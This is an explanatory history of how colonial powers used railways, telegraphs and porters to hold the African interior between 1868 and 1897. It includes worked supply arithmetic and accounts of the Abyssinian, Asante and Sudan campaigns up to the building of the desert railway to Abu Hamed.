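# Railways and telegraphs in the colonial control of the African interior

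## Why conquered territory in the African interior was hard to hold

Between the 1890s and 1914, European governments built railways and telegraph lines into parts of the African interior where their armies could often win battles but could seldom stay. The Sudan Military Railway carried supplies across the desert for a British-led Egyptian army, and the Uganda Railway ran from Mombasa, on the Indian Ocean, to Lake Victoria. One explanation of how colonial rule became permanent is that railways and telegraphs mattered more than rifles and machine guns, because a garrison cannot fight for long without food or a way to call for help.

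Around 1890, African rulers governed most of these regions, though Europeans claimed them on paper. The Khalifa Abdullahi ruled most of Sudan as head of the Mahdist state, an Islamic state that grew out of a revolt against Egypt. Chartered British companies claimed what are now Kenya, Uganda and Zambia, and on 1 January 1891 the German government took over German East Africa (mainland Tanzania, Rwanda and Burundi) from a German chartered company.

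### Winning a battle and holding land

Formal control could mean very little in practice. Germany had officially governed the country of the Hehe, in south-central Tanzania, for more than seven months when a German column marched into it in August 1891. Some 5,000 warriors ambushed the column near Iringa and killed 10 European officers, 290 soldiers and 200 porters, according to *Those Were Difficult Days Indeed*, a history of caravan labour (Greiner 2022).

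Most of the work remained after a victory. Charles Callwell, the British officer who wrote the manual *Small Wars* in 1896, distinguished campaigns to settle occupied territory from campaigns of conquest, which they often followed. Classics of Strategy quotes his view that the campaigns to settle territory were "most difficult to bring to a satisfactory conclusion". An army could gather for a few weeks to fight, but to stay it had to split into small posts that needed food and ammunition all year. Each post depended on a line of communications, the rivers, roads, railways and wires that link a force to its base. The people the army was fighting lived there and did not depend on such a line.

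Consolidation means turning a military victory into lasting control. Four signs show how far it has gone: garrisons eat regularly, troops reach outbreaks of unrest soon enough to make a difference, people pay their taxes, and the government survives revolts.

Tax is a good test of control because officials wanted it early and could not collect it by winning a battle. The British South Africa Company claimed all of the territory that became Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, and sent young graduates inland with instructions to set up taxation before anything else. Gewald (2007), in *Transport Transforming Society*, quotes the notes that one district commissioner, Hubert Harrington, left for his successor. Harrington advised him to go easy on a village whose paddlers ferried the mail seven and a half miles across Lake Bangweulu. He warned that if officials pressed the villagers for tax, they would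 flee to the islands, and nobody else could work the ferry.

### Why goods travelled on people's heads

Porters normally carried goods over long distances in much of East and Central Africa, mainly because of the tsetse fly. The fly transmits trypanosomes, blood parasites that cause a fatal sickness in oxen, horses and donkeys, so the pack trains and ox-wagons used in southern Africa could not work in most of the region. Officials looked for alternatives. Gewald relates that at Fort Jameson, in what is now eastern Zambia, a man named Toby was told to train four zebra to pull the administrator's carriage, but shot them all after one tore his arm.

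Carts did run in the districts that were free of tsetse fly. Condon, the senior transport officer of the Northern Nigeria protectorate, reported in *Notes on the Various Forms of Transport in West Africa* (1907) that a bullock cart there carried about 800 lb, as much as fourteen carriers, but that animal transport was impossible in the rains. On the road to Uganda, other cattle diseases limited animal transport as the fly did elsewhere. According to Matson's *Nandi Resistance to British Rule*, the Uganda Transport Department was so short of draught animals in May 1899 that an officer proposed sending cows from Buddu, west of Lake Victoria, to exchange for oxen.

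Regions without draught animals had no cart roads. In 1904 The Spectator reported the opinion that, after malaria, the worst drawback to travel in Central Africa was that only footpaths crossed it. The main caravan routes of German East Africa were footpaths, so a column marched in single file and could stretch over several kilometres. Thorn bush on both sides kept soldiers from marching alongside to protect the loads. The rains made these problems worse. 1914-1918-online's *Carrier Corps* (2015) records that the British tried draught animals again in East Africa during the First World War, but the attempt failed because of tsetse and paths that had turned to mud.

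Rivers were less useful for transport than they look on a map. Africa has few long navigable stretches, and boats on them mostly depended on paddlers. An official bound for the upper Zambezi spent at least ten days in a canoe before reaching the first company station. The Nile has six numbered cataracts between Aswan and Khartoum, where rapids stop or endanger boats, but Sudan had no good alternative to the river. Winston Churchill wrote in *The River War* that five hundred miles of mountain, swamp or desert separated Sudan's fertile provinces from the sea on every side, and he compared the Nile to a diver's air-pipe.

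### The arithmetic of a porter's load

A porter who carries food also eats it. Suppose the porter sets out with L kilograms, eats c kilograms a day, marches d days to a post and then walks home. The way out uses up cd kilograms and the way back another cd, so the load delivered is

L − 2cd

A porter who sets out with 30 kg of food and eats 1 kg a day, including on the return journey, can deliver 10 kg to a post ten days away and nothing to a post fifteen days away. Francis Galton described the same limit in *The Art of Travel*, a Victorian handbook for explorers, for a traveller in barren country who eats half his load on the way out and the other half on the way home.

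The number of porters needed to supply a garrison grows much faster than the distance they must walk. A garrison of 100 men who each eat 1 kg of food a day, stationed ten days' march away, needs ten porters to arrive every day. Each round trip takes twenty days, so 200 porters must be on the road at any time. The table repeats this calculation for other distances, with no allowance for rest, sickness or ammunition.

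| Days' march from base | Delivered by each porter | Porters needed to feed 100 men |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 kg | 50 |
| 10 | 10 kg | 200 |
| 12 | 6 kg | 400 |
| 14 | 2 kg | 1,400 |
| 15 | 0 kg | no number is enough |

If anything, these values overstate what porters could do. The German administration limited loads in its caravans to 65 lb and later to 60 lb, or 27 kg. Condon's carriers took about 56 lb, and Gewald puts the average in Zambia at no more than 20 kg. Galton's list of stores, under *Outfit* in the handbook, puts the daily ration, c, at between 2 and 4 lb, depending on how concentrated the food is. A 60 lb load with a 3 lb ration lowers the limit to ten days, as does a 20 kg load with a 1 kg ration. Official German caravans covered about 20 km a day, or about 200 km in ten days.

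Yet the Germans did supply posts much further off. Mpwapwa was 19 days' march from Dar es Salaam, and Ujiji, on Lake Tanganyika, was 65 by the official timetable. Porters could reach such places with something left to deliver only because they found most of their food on the way. If they buy a share f of what they eat, the load delivered becomes L − 2(1 − f)cd. For Ujiji, with the same 30 kg load and 1 kg of food a day, f has to exceed about 77 per cent for anything to arrive. If they buy everything, the full 30 kg arrives at any distance, but the food has to be paid for. Northern Nigeria budgeted for this. Carriers earned 9d. a day, and the government advanced 3d. a day as subsistence money, which the European in charge of the convoy held.

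Buying food requires neighbours who have a surplus and will sell it. *Telecommunications and Conflict in German East Africa* (Larson 2022) reports that German engineers building a telegraph line up the coast in 1891 and 1892 issued rations to their labourers, partly because few people lived along the route and partly to prevent quarrels with farmers. In the highlands of western Kenya, according to Matson, the British fort at Kipture in Nandi country sent 1,400 lb of food to the next station in May 1899, enough for about twenty men for a month. Most of it must have come from Kavirondo, nearer the lake, since no Nandi chief had received a present in return for supplies. The Nandi were selling the fort almost nothing. An army that burned crops to punish a district made its own supply problem worse, because the next column through had to carry all its food.

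Depots can also extend the range. Galton explained how a traveller and one porter eat from the porter's pack until half the food is gone. The porter then takes half of what remains for the walk home and buries the rest for the traveller's return. With the figures above, they separate after seven and a half days, and the traveller goes on with a full load, reaching 22.5 days out instead of 15. A second porter adds only five more days. The method also fails if anyone digs up the food, so in hostile country it requires guards, who need food of their own.

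The colonial state also had to compete with traders for porters. Long-distance porterage in Tanzania was a skilled, wage-earning profession before the Germans came, and in the 1890s trade caravans still brought some 100,000 porters a year to the coast. Around 1900 the state had almost 8,000 porters carrying supplies to a little over twenty inland stations, or nearly 400 a station. It paid well on the coast but mostly used force inland. In 1898 Kilimatinde station sent 1,200 "volunteers" towards the coast, and Greiner has no doubt that most were chained prisoners or villagers working off tribute.

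Men whom soldiers had seized in this way threw down their loads and ran when fighting started. Disease could do as much damage as an ambush. In 1899 a huge caravan of Basoga, from what is now eastern Uganda, carried a regiment's baggage down from the interior. Dysentery broke out among them, and Matson counts more than 1,400 dead on the journey home.

### Response time

A government that cannot afford a large garrison everywhere can keep small ones and a reserve to rescue them. Whether this works depends on response time, the time from an outbreak to the arrival of troops:

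response time = news time + decision time + movement time

If a rising broke out 200 km from the reserve, runners covering 40 km a day would bring the news in five days. The commander might take a day to decide, and a column marching 20 km a day would need another ten days to arrive. A small post might not have enough food or cartridges to last those sixteen days. A telegraph station at the post would deliver the news in minutes and cut the total to eleven days. With a railway but no telegraph, the news would still take five days, but trains running at 20 km an hour would move the troops in ten hours. With both, the troops could arrive within two days, and the commander's decision would take up most of that time.

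Shorter times let one reserve cover more land. If help must arrive within ten days, a reserve that relies on runners and marching can, at the speeds just given, protect everything within 120 km, a circle of about 45,000 square kilometres. If the same reserve is on a 400 km railway with a telegraph at every station, the decision takes one day and the train journey at most one. The remaining eight days are enough for a runner to reach the line from a little over 100 km away and for troops to march back out. The same soldiers can now cover about 120,000 square kilometres, in a long band on both sides of the track, but the railway does not help them outside that band.

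Forced marches were a cheap alternative to railways. The German colonial army's training handbook included marches of 40 and even 60 km in a day. Officers' diaries confirm that porters could cover more than 40 km, but they also describe porters collapsing under their loads.

Decision time differs from the other two because a telegraph lets an officer on the spot act on fresh news but also lets headquarters ask questions and send orders. Wilhelm Methner was a German official at Moshi, near Kilimanjaro, in 1906 and 1907. Larson notes that he saw some good in the giraffes that occasionally brought down his telegraph line, because the damage made it harder for the central administration to meddle in district affairs.

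### How a single-track railway and a telegraph line work

A single-track railway has one pair of rails for traffic in both directions. Trains can pass each other only at loops, short lengths of second track that are usually at stations. Station staff coordinate by telegraph or hand over a token so that only one train at a time enters the stretch between two loops. The stretch that takes longest to cross therefore limits the whole line. If crossing it takes two hours, the line can carry at most twelve trains a day, six each way.

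Railways had an advantage over porters because a train uses up much less of its load on the journey. Suppose an engine burns 10 kg of coal per kilometre and pulls 100 tonnes. A run of 300 km and back takes 6 tonnes of coal, so even if the train carries all its own fuel, it delivers 94 tonnes, or more than 3,000 head-loads. A porter who cannot buy food on the way delivers nothing at that distance. This is also why freight to Uganda became so much cheaper after the Uganda Railway opened.

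In return, the line needs constant upkeep. Steam engines need clean water every few dozen kilometres, a serious problem in a desert, as well as fuel, spare parts and a workshop. Gangs have to keep the rails level and the drains open, and one washed-out bridge stops all traffic beyond it. Engines and wagons fit only one gauge, the distance between the rails, so workers have to move cargo by hand where two gauges meet. Gewald points out that trains also cannot detour to collect or deliver goods away from the track. At the railhead, where the rails end, loads pass to boats, animals or porters, and L − 2cd applies again from there.

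A telegraph line is a long electric circuit. When the operator presses a key, current from a battery runs along the wire, and an electromagnet at the other end turns each pulse into a click or a mark on paper. Short and long pulses spell out letters in Morse code. The line needs only one wire because the current can return through the ground. Submarine cables carried messages onward from the coast. Zanzibar joined the world network in 1879, and another cable linked it to Bagamoyo, on the coast of German East Africa, in 1890.

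A telegraph wire must not touch anything that would let the current leak to earth, so it hangs from glass or porcelain insulators on poles. The German coastal line had about twelve poles to the kilometre, and workers cleared a strip 10 to 20 metres wide so that tall plants would not touch the wire in storms. Every splice is a possible weak point, and every station needs charged batteries and a trained operator. One person with an axe can cut the line in a minute, which stops all messages across the break. To repair it, a linesman has to find the break, which may be days from the nearest station, and bring wire and insulators. During a revolt he also needs an escort.

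## 1868 to 1885: expeditions that won battles and withdrew

British armies marched far inland in Abyssinia (now Ethiopia and Eritrea) in 1868, in Asante (in present-day Ghana) in 1874 and in Sudan in 1884–85. Their soldiers carried breech-loading rifles, which fire several times faster than muzzle-loaders, and they won nearly every battle. No permanent railway reached their destinations, and all three armies withdrew. Sudan has two rows in the table because the British tried two routes to Khartoum, its capital.

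| Campaign | Distance | Railway and telegraph | Fighting | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abyssinia, 1868 | 400 miles, Zulla to Magdala | Short railway on the coastal plain; telegraph into the highlands | Won at Arogie and Magdala | No British troops |
| Asante, 1873–74 | About 140 miles, Cape Coast to Kumasi | Telegraph only | Won at Amoaful, burned Kumasi | Asante independent, Britain on the coast |
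| Sudan, by the Nile, 1884–85 | More than 1,800 miles, Alexandria to Khartoum | 87 miles of railway from Wadi Halfa; telegraph | Won at Abu Klea, too late to save Khartoum | Frontier near Wadi Halfa |
| Sudan, from Suakin, 1885 | About 280 miles of planned railway to Berber | Under 20 miles of railway | Held the port against a siege | Garrison in the port |

### Abyssinia: 400 miles, mostly on animals

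The emperor Tewodros II had imprisoned the British consul and other Europeans at Magdala, a mountain fortress. Sir Robert Napier brought an army from India to free them, landing at Zulla on the Red Sea. Henry Hozier, Napier's assistant military secretary, wrote in *British Expedition to Abyssinia* (1869) that the army had to keep open a 400-mile line of communications.

The Abyssinian expedition's railway covered only the start of the route. An advance party landed in October 1867 with a mile of tramway and a dozen light trucks. According to Willans's *Abyssinian Railway* (1870), the troops ran the rails down the beach into the water so that boats could unload straight into the trucks at any tide. By the end of January 1868 the line was halfway to Komayli, where the road entered the mountains about 14 miles from the landing place. The National Army Museum gives a total of 20 miles of track,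 with locomotives from India. That is more than the distance to Komayli, so it probably includes sidings.

The telegraph went further, reaching Sooro, in the pass above Komayli, by the end of January, and infantry in the highlands later cut poles for it, according to Napier's despatch in The Edinburgh Gazette. News for London still had to leave the coast by ship. In November 1867 the Secretary of State for India told Parliament that he had turned down a company's proposal for a cable, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

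Animals carried nearly everything beyond Komayli and, like porters, had to carry their own food. A pack animal could take 190 lb up the pass, but 40 lb of that was its own grain. Harnessed to a cart, the same animal pulled 336 lb as well as its grain, more than twice the 150 lb it could deliver on its back. Hozier writes that until Napier brought in carts, all the available transport could only just feed the small force at Senafe, 70 miles from the sea. The planners in Bombay had provided for 14 divisions of 2,000 animals each, according to an official report in The Gazette. Forty-two elephants carried guns and ammunition.

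Food supplies also limited how many soldiers could fight. Napier wanted three more regiments but did not send for them, because he lacked the food and transport to get them to the highlands. The troops who went forward had to live on meat and eight ounces of flour a day.

British agreements with Tewodros's enemies helped keep the route safe. An envoy of Kassa, the prince of Tigre, found local transport for the British. Hozier believed that one defeat would have turned all these rulers into enemies, and Napier kept a chain of fortified posts along the line in case that happened.

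Napier's army won at Arogie on 10 April 1868 and stormed Magdala three days later. Tewodros killed himself. The army hurried back because the rains could close the pass. On 19 May a sudden flood at Sooro drowned seven camp followers. The Spectator reported that the last division sailed on 2 June. Kassa had begged for British troops to help him establish his rule. Napier refused, but left him mountain guns, muskets and ammunition. In 1872 Kassa became emperor as Yohannes IV. Two of the locomotives ended up at Aden. They were still in store there in 1871–72, according to FibiWiki, a reference site on British India.

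### Asante: porters and a telegraph through the forest

In 1873 an Asante army invaded British-protected territory on the Gold Coast. Early the next year, Sir Garnet Wolseley led a British force against Kumasi, the Asante capital. Kumasi was about 140 miles (225 km) inland through forest, and porters carried the supplies on their heads. At that distance, about eleven days' march, a porter who ate from his own 30 kg load could deliver only 8 kg. So many porters deserted that Wolseley had to make some of his soldiers carry loads.

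The Royal Engineers built a telegraph quickly because they hardly needed poles. The Telegrapher's *The Electric Telegraph on the Gold Coast Africa* describes gangs fixing small insulators to living trees, about eighteen to the mile, close to the spacing on the German coastal line of the 1890s. The gangs worked with a ladder, a gimlet, a saw and an axe, and could finish six miles a day where the bush was fairly clear.

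Wolseley won at Amoaful on 31 January 1874 and entered Kumasi on 4 February. He was short of food and the rains were starting, so he burned the city and left two days later. In the treaty that followed, Asante promised to pay in gold and gave up its claims on the coast, which Britain annexed that year. British troops did not garrison Kumasi until 1896.

### The Nile expedition and the railway to Akasha

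In Sudan the British inherited a railway. Egypt, which then ruled the country, had started it in 1875 at Wadi Halfa, just below the Nile's second cataract (Welsby 2011, *Sudan's First Railway*). By 1877 the line had reached Sarras, 33½ miles to the south, with gradients as steep as 1 in 60 and curves with a radius of only 500 feet. In 1878 Charles Gordon, the governor-general of Sudan, stopped work because he had run out of money. Egypt had spent £E400,000 on the line, which earned £E3,620 that year.

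Gordon returned to Khartoum in February 1884 to evacuate Egyptian soldiers and officials from the Mahdi's revolt, and in March the Mahdi's followers besieged him there. The British government waited until August to prepare a relief expedition. Wolseley, its commander, chose the Nile route, even though Churchill puts the river distance from Aswan to Khartoum at 1,200 miles. His soldiers travelled in whalers, open boats that they could row or sail, and the railway helped carry boats and stores past the second cataract.

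The railway at Wadi Halfa was in poor condition in the autumn of 1884. Of its five locomotives, engineers broke up one for spares and found another lying in a ravine. On 18 October the soldier driving Wolseley's train let the engine's fire plug burn out, and the party was stranded until another train fetched it. Yet by about mid-November the line was carrying 828 tons a week, equal to some 28,000 porters' loads. Welsby notes that it could always carry as much as the rest of the transport brought to it, so the bottlenecks were elsewhere on the route.

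Work on extending the line went too slowly to help Gordon. On 18 January 1885 the railhead was at Murrat Wells, 47 miles from Wadi Halfa. The day before, a camel column that Wolseley had sent across the desert had won the battle of Abu Klea. A few of its men came within sight of Khartoum by steamer on 28 January, two days after the Mahdists had taken the city and killed Gordon.

The government still meant to advance on Khartoum, so it extended the railway. On 25 February Wolseley telegraphed London for 300 skilled platelayers from India. The first new rails reached Alexandria on 31 March. From there they went by train to Assiut, by boat to Aswan, by a short railway round the first cataract and by boat again to Wadi Halfa. Each train delivered about a quarter of a mile of track to the railhead. Six Egyptian soldiers carried each rail into place, and Indian workers bolted the joints.

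Between 4 December 1884 and 7 August 1885 the line advanced 48 miles to Akasha, 87¼ miles from Wadi Halfa, at an average of about 340 yards a day. A letter from Wolseley, however, says it had reached Akasha by 2 July. By August there was no military advance for the line to supply, as the government had announced the withdrawal on 11 May and the army had evacuated Dongola on 5 July.

### The Suakin–Berber Railway

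The shorter route to the upper Nile ran from Suakin, on the Red Sea, to Berber. In July 1884 the War Office shipped material to Suakin for four and a half miles of 18-inch-gauge railway. According to an answer in Hansard, this ended up serving the wharves and depots. In November Lord Hartington, the Secretary of State for War, told Parliament that he did not intend to make further preparations for a line to Berber.

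After Khartoum fell, the government changed its mind and in February 1885 gave the work to the contractors Lucas and Aird. According to Hartington's statement in Hansard, the War Office would pay for the firm's spending on materials and wages, plus a small commission. He could not estimate a completion date. The gauge was 4 ft 8½ in., so trains from Suakin could not have run on the 3 ft 6 in. Nile railway. *The Soudan*, an 1885 newspaper report on Papers Past, describes a route that climbed 2,870 feet in its first 60 miles, much of it along the beds of mountain torrents.

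Indian, Egyptian and Sudanese labourers did most of the unskilled work. They had built 18¾ miles when construction stopped at the end of April, after less than three months. At that pace, the rest of the line would have taken about three years.

They were also building the railway during a siege. Osman Digna, the Mahdist leader in the east, had been trying for months to drive the garrison out of Suakin. Some local groups attacked the railway, while others were willing to work on it and help protect it. Wolseley had little hope of keeping even the finished section without a large part of the force then at Suakin. On 11 May, according to Hansard, Hartington told the Commons that the government did not wish to continue a railway "which we could defend only by a large Military Force".

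By late July rain had damaged part of the track, and local people had reportedly torn up another part. Troops guarded only the first mile and a half. The War Office had sent out 15,000 tons of rails and 345,000 sleepers, according to a statement in Hansard. About one-sixth of this came ashore, and ships took the rest back to England.

According to Hansard, a minister said in April 1887 that the railway's materials had originally cost £315,000. In the same answer he valued the materials that had come back or never left at about £320,000, which is more than the original cost, so the War Office must have counted the two sums differently. Total spending on the railway, after all adjustments, came to about £865,000, or £46,000 for each mile built. In April 1885, according to Hansard, Hartington had estimated the cost of the Nile railway at £400,000 and the government's liabilities up to then for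 Sudan and Upper Egypt at £2,500,000.

Some of the experience was useful later. By May 1885, according to a minister's statement in Hansard, the War Office had made two companies of Royal Engineers the nucleus of a railway corps and was keeping 50 miles of light railway in store. British planners rejected the Suakin route again in the 1890s.

### How the Mahdists took the Nile railway apart

British and Egyptian troops stayed on the Nile line for several months after the government gave up on Khartoum. According to Welsby, the main garrisons in late November 1885 held about 3,200 men between Wadi Halfa and Kosha, which was some 20 miles beyond railhead. That was roughly 30 men per mile. Posts of 30 to 50 men watched the railway between the garrisons.

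Between 2 and 4 December the Mahdists attacked one of these posts, at Ambigol Wells, and wrecked the track on both sides of it, chanting "Railway finish. Telegraph finish. You finish". The post held out until camel troops, a train with reinforcements from Wadi Halfa and a larger force arrived. Another Mahdist force besieged Kosha. The British defeated it at Ginnis on 30 December but then withdrew. By 13 April 1886 all the troops were back in Wadi Halfa.

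In June the Mahdists occupied Akasha and tore up almost 23 miles of rails from there to Ambigol Wells. By November they had reached Sarras, where they destroyed another mile. A detachment went on to Khor Musa, near Wadi Halfa, to break a railway bridge, but Egyptian troops with an armoured train drove the men off after they had destroyed 120 yards of track. In October 1887 raiders took up another 200 yards north of Abka, also beyond Sarras.

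Witnesses disagreed about how the Mahdists wrecked the line. Haggard, an officer who travelled up it in December 1885, wrote that they had burned the sleepers underneath the rails to bend them, as Wolseley recommended in his military handbook. Atteridge, a journalist who saw the line in 1896, called this a legend. He had passed hundreds of rails beside the track and found only two or three bent. The Mahdists had taken the sleepers and the small ironwork and left the rails. Haggard was describing the raid on Ambigol Wells and Atteridge the whole line ten years later, so both may be right. In other places the Mahdists had turned the track over in sections several hundred yards long, with the sleepers still attached. They left most of the embankments and cuttings alone, which made the line much easier to rebuild in 1896.

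### Could the armies have stayed?

The Abyssinian and Asante campaigns cannot prove that an army needed a permanent railway to hold the interior, because neither army tried to hold it. Napier had publicly promised that his army would leave once it had the prisoners. Hozier thought this promise made supply harder, because Kassa was afraid to help people who would soon leave him to face Tewodros alone. An army that meant to stay might have found more reliable allies, or it might have united Tewodros's rivals against it.

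In Sudan the government did consider staying. On 11 May 1885 Hartington described several options, including leaving the troops where they were, between Merawi and Dongola. That would have needed about 9,000 British soldiers and a chain of posts back to Aswan, and he did not think the number could fall much. The government also wanted those soldiers available elsewhere, because Russian troops had attacked an Afghan force at Panjdeh in March and war with Russia seemed possible. Britain could probably have held Dongola, but ministers refused to commit the troops it required.

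The troops withdrew from Akasha even though they had just won a battle and the railway behind them still worked. The line was poor, however, and in December 1885 only three trains ran to Akasha every two days, with each engine able to pull at most ten wagons.

A lack of food and transport held these armies back more than a lack of firepower. Napier had more regiments than he could feed, and Wolseley was undefeated but short of supplies when he left Kumasi. Railways helped little because engineers could not build them as fast as the campaigns moved. The Nile line did not reach Akasha until six months after Gordon's death. At Suakin, guarding the track would have occupied much of the army it was supposed to supply.

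The evidence that rails helped to hold land is better for the few miles of track nearest Wadi Halfa, which the Egyptian army kept in use. When the Mahdists attacked the fort at Khor Musa on 29 August 1888, the reinforcements came by train. But Wadi Halfa also had good river transport from Egypt, so the railway was only one reason the frontier held there.

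## 1896 to 1897: building the Sudan Military Railway

For ten years after the withdrawal of 1886, Egypt controlled the Nile only as far as a few dozen miles south of Wadi Halfa. In March 1896 an Ethiopian army routed an Italian one at Adowa, and Italy asked Britain for a diversion on the Nile. The British government ordered Sir Herbert Kitchener, the Sirdar (the British commander of the Egyptian army), to retake the Sudanese province of Dongola. Over the next twenty months his engineers rebuilt the old railway up the Nile and then laid a new one across the Nubian Desert to Abu Hamed.

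The best-known account of both lines is Churchill's. He served in the campaign of 1898, after the rails had crossed the desert, and he admired Kitchener's gift for organisation. Official despatches, newspaper reports and remains on the ground confirm most of his dates but undermine some of his more entertaining stories.

### Rebuilding the line up the Nile

Kitchener first needed a railway to Kosha, 108 miles from Wadi Halfa, because boats could run from there past Dongola at high water. Trains already ran over the first 33 miles, to Sarras. On the next 53 miles, to Akasha, the engineers could reuse the embankments of 1885 but had to relay much of the track. Beyond Akasha, only ten miles of embankment existed. Churchill gives the distance from Akasha to Kosha as 32 miles, which does not fit his own total. Welsby's table of distances gives about 21.

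The army had no trained railwaymen, so it enlisted a Railway Battalion of 800 unskilled men. A few foremen platelayers came from Lower Egypt at high wages, but most did the job badly. Men from the battalion who had learned the trade on the line gradually replaced them. Work began south of Sarras in late March, and the line had advanced only three miles by 16 April. Construction then sped up, and the line reached Ambigol Wells on 21 May, Akasha on 26 June and Kosha on 4 August.

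Churchill gives most of the credit to Édouard Girouard, a Canadian lieutenant in the Royal Engineers. Girouard had spent two years with the Canadian Pacific Railway and five as traffic manager of the railway at Woolwich Arsenal. Welsby notes that two other lieutenants, Stevenson and Polwhele, began the extension before Girouard took charge. Nine miles of track south of Ambigol Wells had survived and only needed to be cleared of sand.

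Rails for the line beyond Akasha were harder to find. The army had left about twelve miles' worth at Wadi Halfa in 1885, and people there had since used them to hold up roofs and verandas. The engineers pulled them out, damaging many houses. Kitchener also bought assorted rails from Syria and from other light railways. The engineers had only enough bolts for two in each joint instead of four, and trains derailed when these shook loose.

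Egyptian officers and sergeants became station-masters, and the railway controlled its traffic by telephone. Some of the first telephone clerks could write only their own names. Two schools at Wadi Halfa, each held in the shade of a palm tree, taught twenty pupils railway office work.

The engines were the weakest part of the system. At the start, only two of the eight at Wadi Halfa worked, and months later often only three were in service. A timetable for 29 May 1896 allowed six and three-quarter hours for the 64½ miles to Ambigol Wells, less than ten miles an hour. In an unpublished memoir that Welsby quotes, Girouard describes riding on the engine of a troop train when the brakes failed on a 300-foot descent. A short rise two miles further on slowed the train enough for the crew to reverse the engine and slide to the terminus.

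### The flood of August 1896

South of Sarras the line ran for miles along the floor of a dry valley, with no culverts to let water through the banks. Violent storms struck on 25 and 27 August. The floods carried off ballast and embankments and left rails and sleepers hanging in the air. They also wrecked the construction camp, and soldiers later dug some of the escort's rifles out of three feet of sand. Churchill took his description of the hanging rails from Atteridge's *Towards Khartoum*, but Atteridge had left the front by then and relied on official despatches for this part of the campaign.

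Accounts differ on how much track the army lost. Churchill writes of more than twelve miles in one chapter and nearly fourteen in the next. Kitchener reported twenty miles between Sarras and Murrat Wells, although the two stations were only 13½ miles apart. He may have combined the first twelve miles lost with the eight that a later storm destroyed.

Kitchener organised the repairs by telephone and brought 5,000 men to the breaks. Churchill says traffic resumed after seven days. But the later storm struck when the work was two days from completion, and Welsby dates the end of the repairs to 6 September, ten days after the storm of 27 August. Rain had cut the same line in five places in October 1885, so the engineers had some warning that the valley could flood, although Churchill calls the 1896 floods the worst for fifty years.

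The army took Dongola in September and settled at Merawi, further up the river. As the Nile fell, boats could no longer pass between the third cataract and Kerma, so the troops depended on camels to bring supplies from Kosha, where the railway ended. Construction towards Kerma began on 9 October. The engineers had to suspend work three times because the same few engines carried both the rails and the army's food. The line advanced less than half a mile a day on average and reached Kerma, 201 miles from Wadi Halfa, on 4 May 1897.

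The engineers built this extension quickly and soon had to correct it. Welsby's survey found three places where a later alignment with a better bridge ran beside the original, and one of these bridges is dated 1897. The railway lost money, and in 1903 and 1904 workers took up the rails between Kerma and Kosha for use elsewhere.

Official praise for the engineers also needs checking. In its catalogue entry for Girouard's medals, the auction house Noonans (2011) reprints a despatch that credits them with building 110 miles of railway and 250 miles of telegraph in the Dongola campaign. But the whole line to Kosha was 108 miles long, and 33 miles of it already worked when the engineers started.

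### Choosing the desert route

Upstream from Wadi Halfa, the Nile's course runs south past Kerma and Dongola, then bends back north-east through Merawi to Abu Hamed, where it turns south again towards Berber and Khartoum. *The Soudan Railway*, a Times report reprinted in the Manawatu Herald, gives the length of the loop between Wadi Halfa and Abu Hamed as about 700 miles. A railway straight across the desert between the two towns would be about 230 miles long.

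In the first week of December 1896 Kitchener returned from England with permission to continue towards Khartoum. Cataracts blocked the river between Merawi and Abu Hamed, and the rocky banks made a railway there almost impossible. A French expedition was making for the Upper Nile, and Egypt had little money, so he needed a route that was quick and cheap. He could revive the Suakin–Berber railway, follow the camel column's 1885 route across the Bayuda Desert from Korti to Metemma, or cross the Nubian Desert to Abu Hamed.

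Metemma and Berber guarded the way to Khartoum, and Kitchener expected the Khalifa to fight for them. Taking either town required a force too large to feed without a railway, but he could not finish the line while the Mahdists held the town at its end. Both routes also had scattered wells where raiders could drink before cutting the track and starving the troops at the railhead.

Abu Hamed was about 120 miles upriver from Merawi, and the Khalifa treated it as an outpost, so a column small enough to be supplied by camel could capture it before the rails arrived. Trains could then supply a much larger army for the advance on Berber.

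The lack of wells also protected the railway. Raiders would have had to carry water for the ride out and back, which limited their range as food limits a porter's, while the builders could bring water by train. Egypt already had a garrison at the wells of Murat, on the caravan road from Korosko to Abu Hamed (not Murrat Wells on the Nile line). The desert did not stop every raid, however. Atteridge records that the Mahdists cut the telegraph wire to Murat in the spring of 1896.

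Kitchener deserves credit for backing the desert railway and getting it finished, but he did not invent the scheme. Welsby relates that the Egyptian army began a railway from Korosko towards Abu Hamed around the end of 1895. Birch, a railway engineer, claimed that such a line could advance 10 to 15 miles a day and would cost a little over £200,000. The money for the Korosko line ran out, and in April 1896 the army dismantled what it had built and used the material on the Nile line. Atteridge, who finished his book in January 1897, also suggested a light railway to Murat as the start of an advance on Abu Hamed. According to Churchill, eminent railway engineers unanimously told Kitchener that the desert line was impossible, and distinguished soldiers called it absurd. Kitchener may well have heard such advice, but others had already thought the idea practical.

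Kitchener chose to start the line at Wadi Halfa, which had workshops and a working railway, although starting at Korosko would have saved 48 hours on the voyage up from Aswan. Choosing Wadi Halfa also meant choosing a gauge of 3 ft 6 in. The Nile line had used this gauge since 1875, and its engines and wagons could not have run on a desert line of any other gauge. In an article that Noonans reprints, Ralph Moore-Morris suspects a hidden motive, because the gauge suited Cecil Rhodes's dream of a railway from the Cape to Cairo, but the need to use the same engines and wagons is a simpler explanation.

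### Girouard's estimates

Girouard drew up the estimates in a hut at Wadi Halfa. The number of workers determined how much food and water the trains had to carry, and the length of the line determined how much water the engines used. Both loads affected the number of engines needed, and more engines required more coal, oil, spare parts and lathes. The finished list filled a volume several inches thick.

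Kitchener sent Percy Girouard to England to buy the equipment. Girouard ordered fifteen new engines and two hundred trucks, and Rhodes, who was buying for the Cape railways, lent him several heavy engines. The railway eventually needed nearly forty engines. These were of ten different patterns, and each pattern required its own stock of spares. Durham University has a photograph of one of the engines, which was built in America.

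The working parties had to wait for trains, although Churchill claims that they never had to wait for so much as a piece of brass wire. Moore-Morris blames most of the delays on faulty machinery and on inexperienced drivers, who ruined old engines in the sand. Once a train with a broken axle blocked the line and left a gang without water. Lieutenant Newcombe, who had a reputation for clearing wrecks, built a diversion round it within 24 hours.

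### How the line crossed the desert

The railhead was a canvas town of about 2,500 people that moved forward every few days. It had a station, stores, a post office, a telegraph office and a canteen. An engine took the men who built the embankment out to work at three in the morning. The material train arrived around dawn with its own water and about 2,500 yards of rails, sleepers and fittings. It carried the platelaying gangs to the end of the track.

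The workers unloaded material for a hundred yards of track at a time. They set out the sleepers and spiked the rails to every other one, which was enough for the engine to creep forward with the next hundred yards of material. Gangs behind the train drove in the remaining spikes and packed ballast under the sleepers, so that in the evening the engine could push the empty trucks and the workers home over a finished line. A second train came at noon with food, water and letters.

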